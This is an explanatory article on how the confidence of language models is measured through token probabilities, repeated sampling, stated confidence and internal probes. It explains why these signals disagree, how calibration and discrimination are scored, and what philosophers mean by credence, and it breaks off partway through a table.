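# Deciding which confidence signal counts when a language model's signals disagree

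## Four ways to measure how confident a language model is

Language models get some answers wrong, so a person or program that receives an answer has to decide whether to rely on it. Knowing how confident the model is would help. Researchers measure this in four main ways: they read the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs, ask the model how sure it is, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. These methods can produce four different numbers for the same answer, and whoever has to act on that answer then needs a reason to choose one of them.

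The methods seem meant to measure what philosophers call a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe credences as mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* thinks it three times as likely that he did as that he did not. Whether language models have such states is an open question, but each method is only a procedure for getting a number and can be carried out the same way whether or not they do.

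### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which the person running the model sets. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At temperature 1, these become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 10, it falls to 0.27, close to the 0.25 of an even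 split.

To generate text, the program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same question can therefore lead to many different answers. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at every step, so it returns the same string every time.

### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a model in which country the Limpopo river reaches the sea. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with "Mozambique", which is a single token in its vocabulary. The four values below are invented.

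| Signal | Value | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.92 | The softmax probability of the token "Mozambique" at temperature 1, directly after the reasoning in this response |
| Sampled-answer frequency | 0.61 | 100 fresh responses at temperature 1, each with its own reasoning, of which 61 arrive at Mozambique |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | The number the model writes when a follow-up prompt asks how probable it is that the answer is correct |
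| Probe readout | 0.45 | The output of a small classifier, trained to predict correctness, on the network's activations at the last token of the answer |

A token with a probability of 0.92 can turn up in only 61 of 100 samples because the 0.92 is calculated after one particular stretch of reasoning, which already pointed towards Mozambique, while the 0.61 averages over many. If the model answered at once with a single word, sampling at temperature 1 would estimate that word's probability, and the two figures would differ only by chance.

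### Token-probability confidence

The simplest confidence score is the softmax probability of a one-token answer. Multiple-choice tests allow this because the model can answer with a letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic. They showed the model lettered options and read the probability of each letter. They noted that without visible options, the probability would be split between "Washington" and longer ways of naming the same man.

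Longer answers need a rule for combining tokens. The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(answer) = Πᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, question)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 in this case. Kim and Kang (2026) use it as their main token score in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that normalizing by length treats long answers as no more uncertain on average than short ones, though sometimes they are.

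Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a score called P(True). The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the probability of option A. P(True) measures how likely the model is to label a proposed answer true, rather than how likely it is to produce that answer's wording. Both probabilities come directly from the softmax and both are called "token probability", so readers need to know the prompt to interpret a reported figure.

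### Sampled-answer frequency

Repeated sampling costs more computation but depends less on how the model happens to word its answer. The usual procedure, as in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), is to draw m independent answers, for instance 20, and take the share that matches answer a:

f(a) = (number of samples that match a) / m

The measured confidence depends on which answers count as matching. If 49 of the 100 responses about the Limpopo end with the bare word "Mozambique" and 12 with a phrase such as "on the coast of Mozambique", comparing strings gives 0.49 and comparing meanings gives 0.61. Kuhn and colleagues use a smaller language model to group answers by checking whether two answers imply each other when read with the question. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, so the meaning *Paris*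 has a probability of 0.9.

They then summarize the spread over meanings as semantic entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), where c runs over the groups. Merging the two Paris answers lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. Entropy describes the question as a whole and is zero when every sample agrees. It is not the probability of any one answer, though studies often group it with frequency.

The result also depends on the temperature and the number of samples. In the textbook example, the same scores would produce "all" in 44% of draws at temperature 1 and in 95% at temperature 0.1. A frequency of 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 samples and about 0.11 with 20.

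### Stated confidence

A researcher can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number or category. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) call this stated confidence "verbal confidence" in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* Kim and Kang use a common prompt that asks for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct, and nothing else. Other prompts ask for a whole number up to 100, or let the model reason before it rates itself.

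Confidence reported in words needs a scale to convert it to numbers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) maps thirteen phrases to numbers, for example "Almost Certain" to 0.95, "Likely" to 0.70 and "About Even" to 0.50. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) adds a format that uses no confidence words. The model can either answer, gaining one point if it is right and losing two if it is wrong, or pass for zero points. The expected score for answering is positive when p − 2(1 − p) > 0, that is, when the probability p of being right exceeds two thirds. If the model maximizes its expected score, its choice shows only whether p is above or below two thirds.

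A stated number itself consists of tokens, which makes hybrids possible. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes one from the probabilities of the ten digits d that can express the model's confidence, each standing for a tenth of the scale:

c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the digit 9 and 0.3 to the digit 5, c is 0.83, although the model would usually write 9. In the paper, this estimator is called "token probability", but the tokens are those of the confidence report, not the answer. Similarly, the paper's "self-consistency" score is the average stated confidence among the responses that share the majority answer. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking how each score is computed.

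### Probe readouts

For every token, the network passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, from layer to layer. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from h, usually while the language model itself stays fixed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard linear form:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training on questions with known answers sets the weights w and the offset b. In the Limpopo example, w · h + b equals −0.2, and σ(−0.2) is 0.45.

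The meaning of a probe's output depends on what the probe learned to predict. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained a correctness probe to predict the share of right answers across 50 samples of a question, and a confidence probe to predict the number the model states. On held-out questions, the correctness probe explained up to 55% of the variance in its target and the confidence probe up to 85%. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the space of hidden states. Ghosh and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would vary in meaning more than is typical. When a paper reports "the model's internal confidence", the phrase may refer to any of these quantities.

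The position of the hidden state also matters. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output, P(IK), to estimate the probability that "I know" the answer. They drew 30 samples per question, and if 20 were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question labeled "know" and 10 labeled "don't know". Xia and colleagues built a simpler version that uses only the hidden state at the question's last token, so it measures confidence about the question and doesn't depend on the answer. When they asked a Llama model which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, this P(IK) was 0.90 for both "Convex" and "Concave".

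Not everyone can compute all of these signals. Of the 27 methods in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 11 need only the model's output. The other 16 need token scores or hidden states, so in practice they are mostly limited to open models.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually judge a confidence signal by whether it predicts correct answers. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it as requiring that predictions made with confidence p be right with probability p, so about 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so the fact that the Limpopo reaches the sea in Mozambique doesn't by itself show that 0.92 is well calibrated or 0.45 badly calibrated.

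The common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin m by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them are right. Their accuracy is 0.80, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gives the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6, and 22 are right, so their accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

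Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four scores would change their calibration but not the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

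A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that assigns 0.5 confidence to every answer when half of the answers are right. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for spotting errors. Two signals can also be about equally good at discrimination but differ in calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the model's stated confidence had nearly the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts to which the model gave a confidence of 0.93 were correct 70% of the time.

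### Which number is the model's confidence?

Both standards compare a signal with the world (in the example, with the place where a river ends), not with how confident the model is. Nobody has a separate measurement of the model's confidence to compare the four numbers with. The spread in the example is realistic. For a single answer from a Mistral model, Xia and colleagues recorded a token score of 0.99, a P(True) of 0.08, a stated confidence of 1.00 and a P(IK) of 0.70.

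Keeling and Street take seriously the possibility that language models have credences that existing techniques fail to track. One of the four signals may track them while the others are poor substitutes. Or each signal may accurately measure something else: how strongly one line of reasoning favors an answer, how much answers vary across many lines of reasoning, how the model tends to describe itself, or a pattern that helps to predict errors. If the readings are 0.92, 0.61, 0.90 and 0.45, it is unclear whether any of them is the model's confidence.

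## When the signals really disagree and when they only seem to

The four readings in the Limpopo example range from 0.45 to 0.92, but they don't necessarily conflict, just as a thermometer showing 20 °C doesn't conflict with one showing 68 °F. Confidence signals can differ because they use different scales, describe different answers, or follow different text. Researchers have to match all three before they can tell how much the signals really disagree.

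### Level, ranking and answer

Two signals disagree in level when one is higher on every question, in ranking when they order the questions differently, and in answer when they favor different answers to the same question. In the invented example below, a model states its confidence in four answers, and the last two columns give two possible sets of token scores.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Token score, case A | Token score, case B |
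|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both sets of token scores average 0.55, far below the average stated confidence of about 0.88. In case A the signals differ only in level, since halving each token score and adding 0.6 gives the stated confidence exactly. In case B no rescaling that preserves the order of the token scores can make them match the stated confidences, because answer 1 has a higher stated confidence than answer 2 but a lower token score. Since AUROC depends only on order, two signals with different AUROCs for the same answers must rank them differently.

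Two confidence signals can have different averages just because they are calculated differently. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, gave grade-school math problems to a Llama model with three billion parameters. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, while a score based on the probability of the whole answer averaged 64.6%. That score is a rescaled log-probability rather than a probability. The most probable answer in the dataset scored 1 and the least probable ones scored 0, so a different set of questions would have changed the average. Rescaling cannot explain the difference in AUROC (0.548 for stated confidence and 0.838 for the probability-based score), though the two runs did not cover the same number of questions.

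Recalibration removes differences in level more systematically by replacing each score with the hit rate of answers that received similar scores. Ghosh and colleagues did this separately for each combination of model and task, and the average difference between stated confidence and agreement among samples fell to −0.006. The procedure nearly guarantees this, because it pulls both signals towards the same hit rate. The difference still varied across individual questions, with a standard deviation of 0.114.

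Recalibration can also make signals look more alike than they are. Across all questions, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe readout was 0.086 before recalibration and 0.83 after (1 means both signals rank the questions in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated). Most of the rise comes from differences in task difficulty. Both recalibrated signals are low on hard tasks and high on easy ones, so they correlate across tasks even if they are unrelated within each task.

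A cutoff can also make most disagreements run in one direction. Ghosh and colleagues counted 90 questions with recalibrated stated confidence below 0.5 and sample agreement above it, but only 9 with the reverse. This does not necessarily mean that the models understated their confidence. In eight of nine combinations, recalibrated stated confidence never passed 0.5, so the reverse could not occur.

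Two signals can also correlate weakly without ordering questions differently. If one of them hardly varies, it barely orders the questions at all and cannot correlate strongly with anything. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, Google's Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for 292 of 296 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test with ten options per question.

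When a study uses a separate prompt for each confidence signal, it is easy to overlook that the signals may refer to different answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared two prompts on exam questions in African languages, and the models chose the same option under both only 73% of the time. When each signal was scored on the answers from its own prompt, ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token-probability confidence. Stated confidence still had the higher error on questions where both prompts produced the same option, so the mismatch in answers did not cause the gap. In English, the two signals were about equally well calibrated.

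### Four conditions for a real conflict

Two readings can conflict only if they concern the same proposition and the same answer string, and the model has the same context at the same moment. The first condition excludes some comparisons. For example, "The Limpopo reaches the sea in Mozambique" and "ten samples will vary more than usual" are different propositions. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe on the second kind, so a low readout does not contradict a high stated confidence in the answer.

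Two confidence signals can differ without disagreeing when more than one wording is correct. Suppose a model translating a sentence assigns 0.48 to "big" and 0.47 to "large", and either would be correct. It can also state 95% confidence in "big" without contradiction, because 0.48 measures a choice between words. This is called surface form competition. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared the two kinds of signal word by word in translations from English into five languages, and no correlation exceeded 0.19. Competition between synonyms may partly explain the low correlations. A difference in context may also contribute, because the researchers asked for confidence in separate prompts and didn't tell the model that the translation was its own. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings, as Kuhn and colleagues do, would address the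 competition between synonyms but not the difference in context.

A model may also report its confidence after seeing its own answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence prompt contains the question, the four options and the model's earlier answer. The token probability of that answer depends only on the text before it, whereas the stated confidence also depends on the answer itself, so a gap between them could mean that the model revised its assessment after seeing the answer. P(True) is a closer match to stated confidence because it is also measured after the proposed answer. Even when a model gives its answer and a number in one reply, the number comes second. Stated confidence in a finished answer can therefore meet the same-moment condition only approximately.

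Reasoning models break this condition most clearly, because they often settle their doubt before they write the answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports token-probability scores 3–20% higher in the final answer than in the reasoning before it. *TERMINATOR* (2026) locates a spike in token confidence where the final answer first appears within the reasoning. The relation between the probability of answer a before reasoning and its probability after a particular line of reasoning r is:

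P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) · P(a | question, r)

If 64% of the lines of reasoning leave "Mozambique" at 0.92 and the other 36% leave it at 0.06, the average is 0.61. The readings of 0.92 and 0.61 in the Limpopo example can therefore both be correct, because they apply to different moments.

Averaging token confidence over the reasoning does not recover the earlier doubt. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 math problems from a small reasoning model. A popular score, the lowest average confidence in any window of 2,048 tokens, mostly measured the length of the solution. Once Mallappa accounted for length, the score did not predict correctness.

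### The same answer after different text

The remaining condition is context, which Kim and Kang set out to test. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, for 20 combinations in all, and asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then recomputed each answer's token score with different text before it, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout.

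| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question, ending in "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The bare question, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| A request for a short guess and nothing else | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original request for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better in the first two rows, and the token score ranks them better in the last two. The better signal changed between the first and last rows in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear reversals. It also changed in 8 under ECE. The ECE gap between the signals changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap in the bare context (0.304). Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same answers if one compared the signals after a bare question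 and the other used the original prompt.

The change in level is just as large. The models stated an average confidence of about 0.91 for their right answers and 0.81 for their wrong ones, which appears to be roughly 0.7 above the mean token score of 0.149. The gap is only 0.1 to 0.2 when the token scores come from the prompt that produced the answers. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a terse answer is improbable even when the model would get the question right.

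Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Along one sequence of edits, that instruction raised the token score's AUROC by 0.109, while the request for a probability lowered it by 0.002. This helps reconcile two other results. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that removing the request for confidence from their prompts had little effect on the token probabilities. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found a large effect, with the ECE of token-probability confidence rising from 0.11 with a plain multiple-choice prompt to 0.28 when the model also had to hedge its answer in words. But their second prompt also included five worked examples, so the two prompts differed in much more than whether the model had to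 express confidence.

Rescaling doesn't undo the effect of context. Kim and Kang recalibrated the token scores separately within each context and computed the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. The score was still 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 in the original prompt.

The original prompt could have an unfair advantage because the models chose their answers there, so Kim and Kang repeated the test with answers that the models had given to the short-guess request. The token score's AUROC for these answers was 0.573 after the bare question, 0.730 in the guess-and-probability prompt and 0.775 in the short-guess request itself. Scoring an answer in the prompt that produced it does help, but most of the improvement over the bare question also appears in the guess-and-probability prompt, which did not produce these answers.

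The other choices mattered less, or only in some contexts. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 in the original prompt. Using the first token's probability instead of the average over the answer changed it by 0.05 to 0.06, and using other estimators of calibration error changed it by at most 0.027. The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. But when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, context had a small effect on four of the five and never changed which signal had the higher AUROC. The multiple-choice prompt already asks for only a letter, which is the kind of instruction that made the difference elsewhere.

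Kim and Kang also tested what stated confidence responds to by inserting an answer into the model's reply and letting the model write only the probability. Correct reference answers received just 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong answers taken from other models' replies to the same questions. The two answers received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. But absurd answers, which were correct answers to a different question, received an average confidence of only 0.18.

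The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than whether a plausible answer was correct. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the reference spelling received 0.114 more confidence than the first accepted alternative, and plausible wrong answers received 0.019 more than that alternative. A researcher who reads the token score from the model's own wording and asks for confidence in the reference wording could therefore measure a gap caused by the difference in wording rather than by the signals.

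These experiments used short English questions, with no reasoning before the answer.

### A large gap on hard questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, each with five versions of the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, five chat models had accuracies of 16–29%. Their average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token-probability confidence on the same questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.608–0.783 for stated confidence and 0.085–0.497 for token-probability confidence.

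Paraphrasing can't explain this gap, because the answers were single letters. The gap also doesn't depend on one way of asking for confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a decimal between 0 and 1 in the first round and a percentage in the second. Stated confidence remained above both accuracy and token-probability confidence in every model.

The researchers measured the two signals in different contexts and at different moments. They read the token probability at the first token of the answer, then asked for the stated confidence in a follow-up message. They also divided the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of all valid letters. Across all the benchmarks, this normalization changed the ECE of token-probability confidence by 0.149 on average. In one extreme case, the ECE was 0.891 without it and 0.066 with it. The comparison with accuracy is also weaker because,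 on another benchmark, the scoring rule marked many correct answers wrong when the model reasoned before answering.

The audit also left out prompts for which fewer than 80% of replies contained a readable number. With one version of the prompt, a Mistral model almost never gave a readable number on three of the five benchmarks.

On the four easier benchmarks, the difference in ECE between the two signals was usually near zero or negative. The large gap thus appears on questions that these models mostly get wrong. It is also a difference in the overall level of confidence, which recalibration could remove. The averages don't show whether the signals rank the questions differently.

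### Current commercial models

The same comparison is mostly impossible on the strongest commercial models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only OpenAI's GPT family still offers them across several releases. Probes are also limited to open models, so outside researchers usually have only stated confidence and repeated sampling.

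Both can be far too high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its answers in the 90–100 confidence band. Its stated confidence for these averaged 98.5, but it was right 83% of the time. The same model's confidence averaged only 62 in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of judging an author's age, and had no detectable relation to whether it was right.

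Agreement between samples can also overstate accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself 94% of the time on 48 graduate-level science questions, but its most frequent answer was right for only 58% of them. These studies compare each signal with the correct answers, not with another signal.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, come closer to a direct comparison. They collected stated confidence and three additional samples for the same 100 trivia questions, using two model families. One model made nine errors and the other eight, and in six of these 17 cases all the extra samples supported the wrong answer. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. With so few errors, this means that stated confidence wrongly ordered only about 30 to 50 pairs of a right and a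 wrong answer per model. Even a wrong answer that all the samples supported must therefore have received lower stated confidence than at least about 40% of the right answers. Stated confidence thus separated answers that had equal support among the samples. More samples might have separated some of them too, since three can produce only four different frequencies.

### How much disagreement survives

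Zhang and colleagues come closest to meeting all four conditions. They tested 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply, and the researchers compared this rating with the probability of the chosen option. Both signals had the same proposition, answer and prompt, and differed only slightly in timing, because the rating followed the answer.

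When each signal was averaged over a whole task, model and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48, but across individual questions the correlation was only 0.135. The question-level correlation matters more to a person deciding whether to rely on one answer.

Some of this shortfall arises without any conflict between the signals, because in many chat models both cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in the correlations (R² of 0.498) from properties of the models, tasks and scores, and the spread of the scores was among the strongest predictors.

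Noise further lowers the correlation between signals. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same fixed answers again in equivalent words, stated confidence shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For OpenAI's older GPT-4o, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* gives correlations of 0.33 to 0.51 among confidence in words, confidence in numbers and recalibrated log-probability. The two stated forms correlated no more strongly with each other than one of them did with the log-probability. If two stated forms correlate at 0.5 because half the variation in each is noise, even a perfect measurement of what they share would correlate with either at only about 0.7.

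Differences in level therefore deserve the least weight. Matching the context shrank the gap in Kim and Kang's experiment from about 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and recalibration can remove an average gap. Differences in ranking are harder to remove. With Kim and Kang's original prompt, and with the answers and context matched, the two signals had AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.702, so they must have ordered some answers differently. A correlation of 0.135 is too low to be explained by noise of the size seen in GPT-4o, though compressed scores could explain part of it. So in open models the signals really do disagree about some individual answers, but the size of the disagreement is uncertain. For the leading commercial models, outsiders mostly cannot measure how far stated confidence differs from token probabilities.

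## What a signal would have to do to be the model's credence

When two confidence signals disagree about the same answer in the same context, asking which one counts can mean asking which best predicts whether the answer is correct, which is the model's own degree of belief, or which the model should convey to the person who asked. These three questions may or may not pick out the same signal.

Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis, but hospital records show that she is right only 60% of the time when she is that sure. A colleague who wants to predict whether the diagnosis is correct should use 60%, though the doctor's own degree of belief is 90%. What she should tell the patient is less clear. If she has never seen the records, "90%" is sincere but too high. If the hospital makes her say "60%" without telling her why, the patient gets a better estimate that doesn't reflect what she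 believes.

A probe's score can predict a language model's errors well without being the model's degree of belief. If the model often makes mistakes about obscure rivers, a probe trained to predict correctness can learn to give low scores to questions about them, even if the model doesn't use that pattern. Stated confidence can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Keeling and Street cite researchers on stated confidence who warned that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

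Researchers can find out which signal best predicts correct answers by counting right and wrong answers, but to decide which signal is the model's credence, they also need an account of what a degree of belief is.

### What credences do

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats credence as a propositional attitude, which is a state directed at a proposition, such as believing that it will rain today or wanting it to. Two attitudes toward the same proposition, such as a strong hope for rain and a strong expectation of it, differ mainly in the part each plays in thought and action.

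A credence responds to evidence. Dark clouds should raise a woman's credence in rain whether or not she wants rain. Her credences should also fit together, so if her credence in rain is 0.25, her credence in no rain should be 0.75. Her credences and desires together guide her choices. Suppose carrying an umbrella is as bad for her as losing $1, and getting soaked is as bad as losing $5. At a credence of 0.25 in rain, going without an umbrella has an expected cost of 0.25 × $5 = $1.25, so she should take one. At a credence of 0.1, the expected cost is only $0.50, so she should leave it at home. Sincere speech should also reflect credence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that people should say they are certain only if their credence is very high.

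Credences need not be active all the time. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode such dormant attitudes, and its activations would encode the ones active at a given moment. If so, a probe on the activations could read only an active credence, which may change as the model reasons.

Philosophers disagree about whether a credence is more than a pattern in behavior. Mentalists hold that it is a real state of mind that, together with desires, causes behavior. On their view, a state inside the woman helps make her take the umbrella, and a measurement of her credence is right if it matches that state. Behaviorists regard credences as a way of describing choices. Keeling and Street trace this view to results such as a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage proved that if a person's preferences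 among actions obey certain rules (for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then exactly one set of credences represents her as maximizing expected utility.

The philosopher Ramsey had already moved away from a psychological reading in a short 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*. The note replaced the account in his earlier essay, "Truth and Probability", with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. On the later reading, a credence of 0.25 describes how a person's choices have to fit together, not the strength of something she feels.

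A third tradition treats attributing beliefs as a problem of interpretation. David Lewis imagined an investigator who knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson, who had set out the problem a year earlier, allowed the investigator only facts about behavior. Chalmers applies this program to AI systems. With a language model, Lewis's investigator could use a probe readout as evidence, but Davidson's could use only the model's outputs.

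### Beliefs inferred from outputs

The simplest behavioral test is to ask the model what it believes. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) attribute a belief to a model if it consistently affirms a statement when asked about it directly. They gave models linked statements such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". They counted a model that accepted the first two as coherent if it also accepted the third. Coherence varied between models, with no clear trend. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering gives a narrow view of a model's beliefs, and that the consistency might not carry over to other tests. Their test also yields only belief or disbelief, not a degree of belief.

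In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for degrees of belief, and their tests included decisions. They started from interpretationism, the idea that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behavior well enough. In one of their three domains, nine models saw the clinical details of 500 patients. For each patient, a model gave the probability of chronic kidney disease as a number, made two ratings in five categories, and made 13 yes-or-no decisions under different instructions. The other domains were Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out each other's hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments.

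Smolin and Wilder then looked for one number z between 0 and 1 per case that could account for all 16 outputs. For decision j, their model is:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = αⱼ + βⱼ · log [z / (1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0

Because βⱼ is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. When z was inferred from some of the outputs and used to predict the others, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of outputs in the right order in the most capable models, but were much worse in weaker models. Describing each case with two numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

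A number that predicts decisions could just reflect a general inclination to say yes. The instructions help rule this out. Some set a probability above which the model should act, some penalized a missed case r times as heavily as a false alarm, and some offered a bet that won r points or lost one. Under all three, a model that maximizes its expected score should act when the probability exceeds 1/(r + 1), which is 20% if r is 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra switched from no to yes close to the instructed thresholds, largely regardless of the framing. Google's small Gemma 3 4B followed them much less closely.

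The threshold test cannot independently confirm the level of a model's stated confidence, because Smolin and Wilder use the model's stated probability to fix the scale of z. If a model's stated probabilities were all too high for the way it acts, their method would show shifted thresholds, not a lower credence.

Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs together, counting only performance above chance. For example, if the other outputs together ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ordered 88%, the share would be 0.38/0.40, or 95%, since chance is 50%. On an interpretationist view, this makes stated confidence a strong candidate for these models' credence, at least in the kind of decisions tested. But the comparison did not include token probabilities of answers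 or probe readouts, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Four standards for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside the network, partly because the payments economists use to get people to report their credences honestly may not work on a language model. One scheme pays $1 − (1 − x)² if an event happens and $1 − x² if it doesn't, where x is the credence the person reports. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects $0.79 from reporting 0.7 but only $0.75 from reporting 0.9. A language model can't collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered the behavior of language models too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though Smolin and Wilder's results weaken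 that point for the strongest models. Internal access is still an advantage, since researchers can read and edit a network's activations in a way that they cannot with a brain.

They propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. They show by counterexample that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own, and similar counterexamples exist for the other two standards.

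| Standard | What it requires | What could meet it without being a belief |
|---|---|---|
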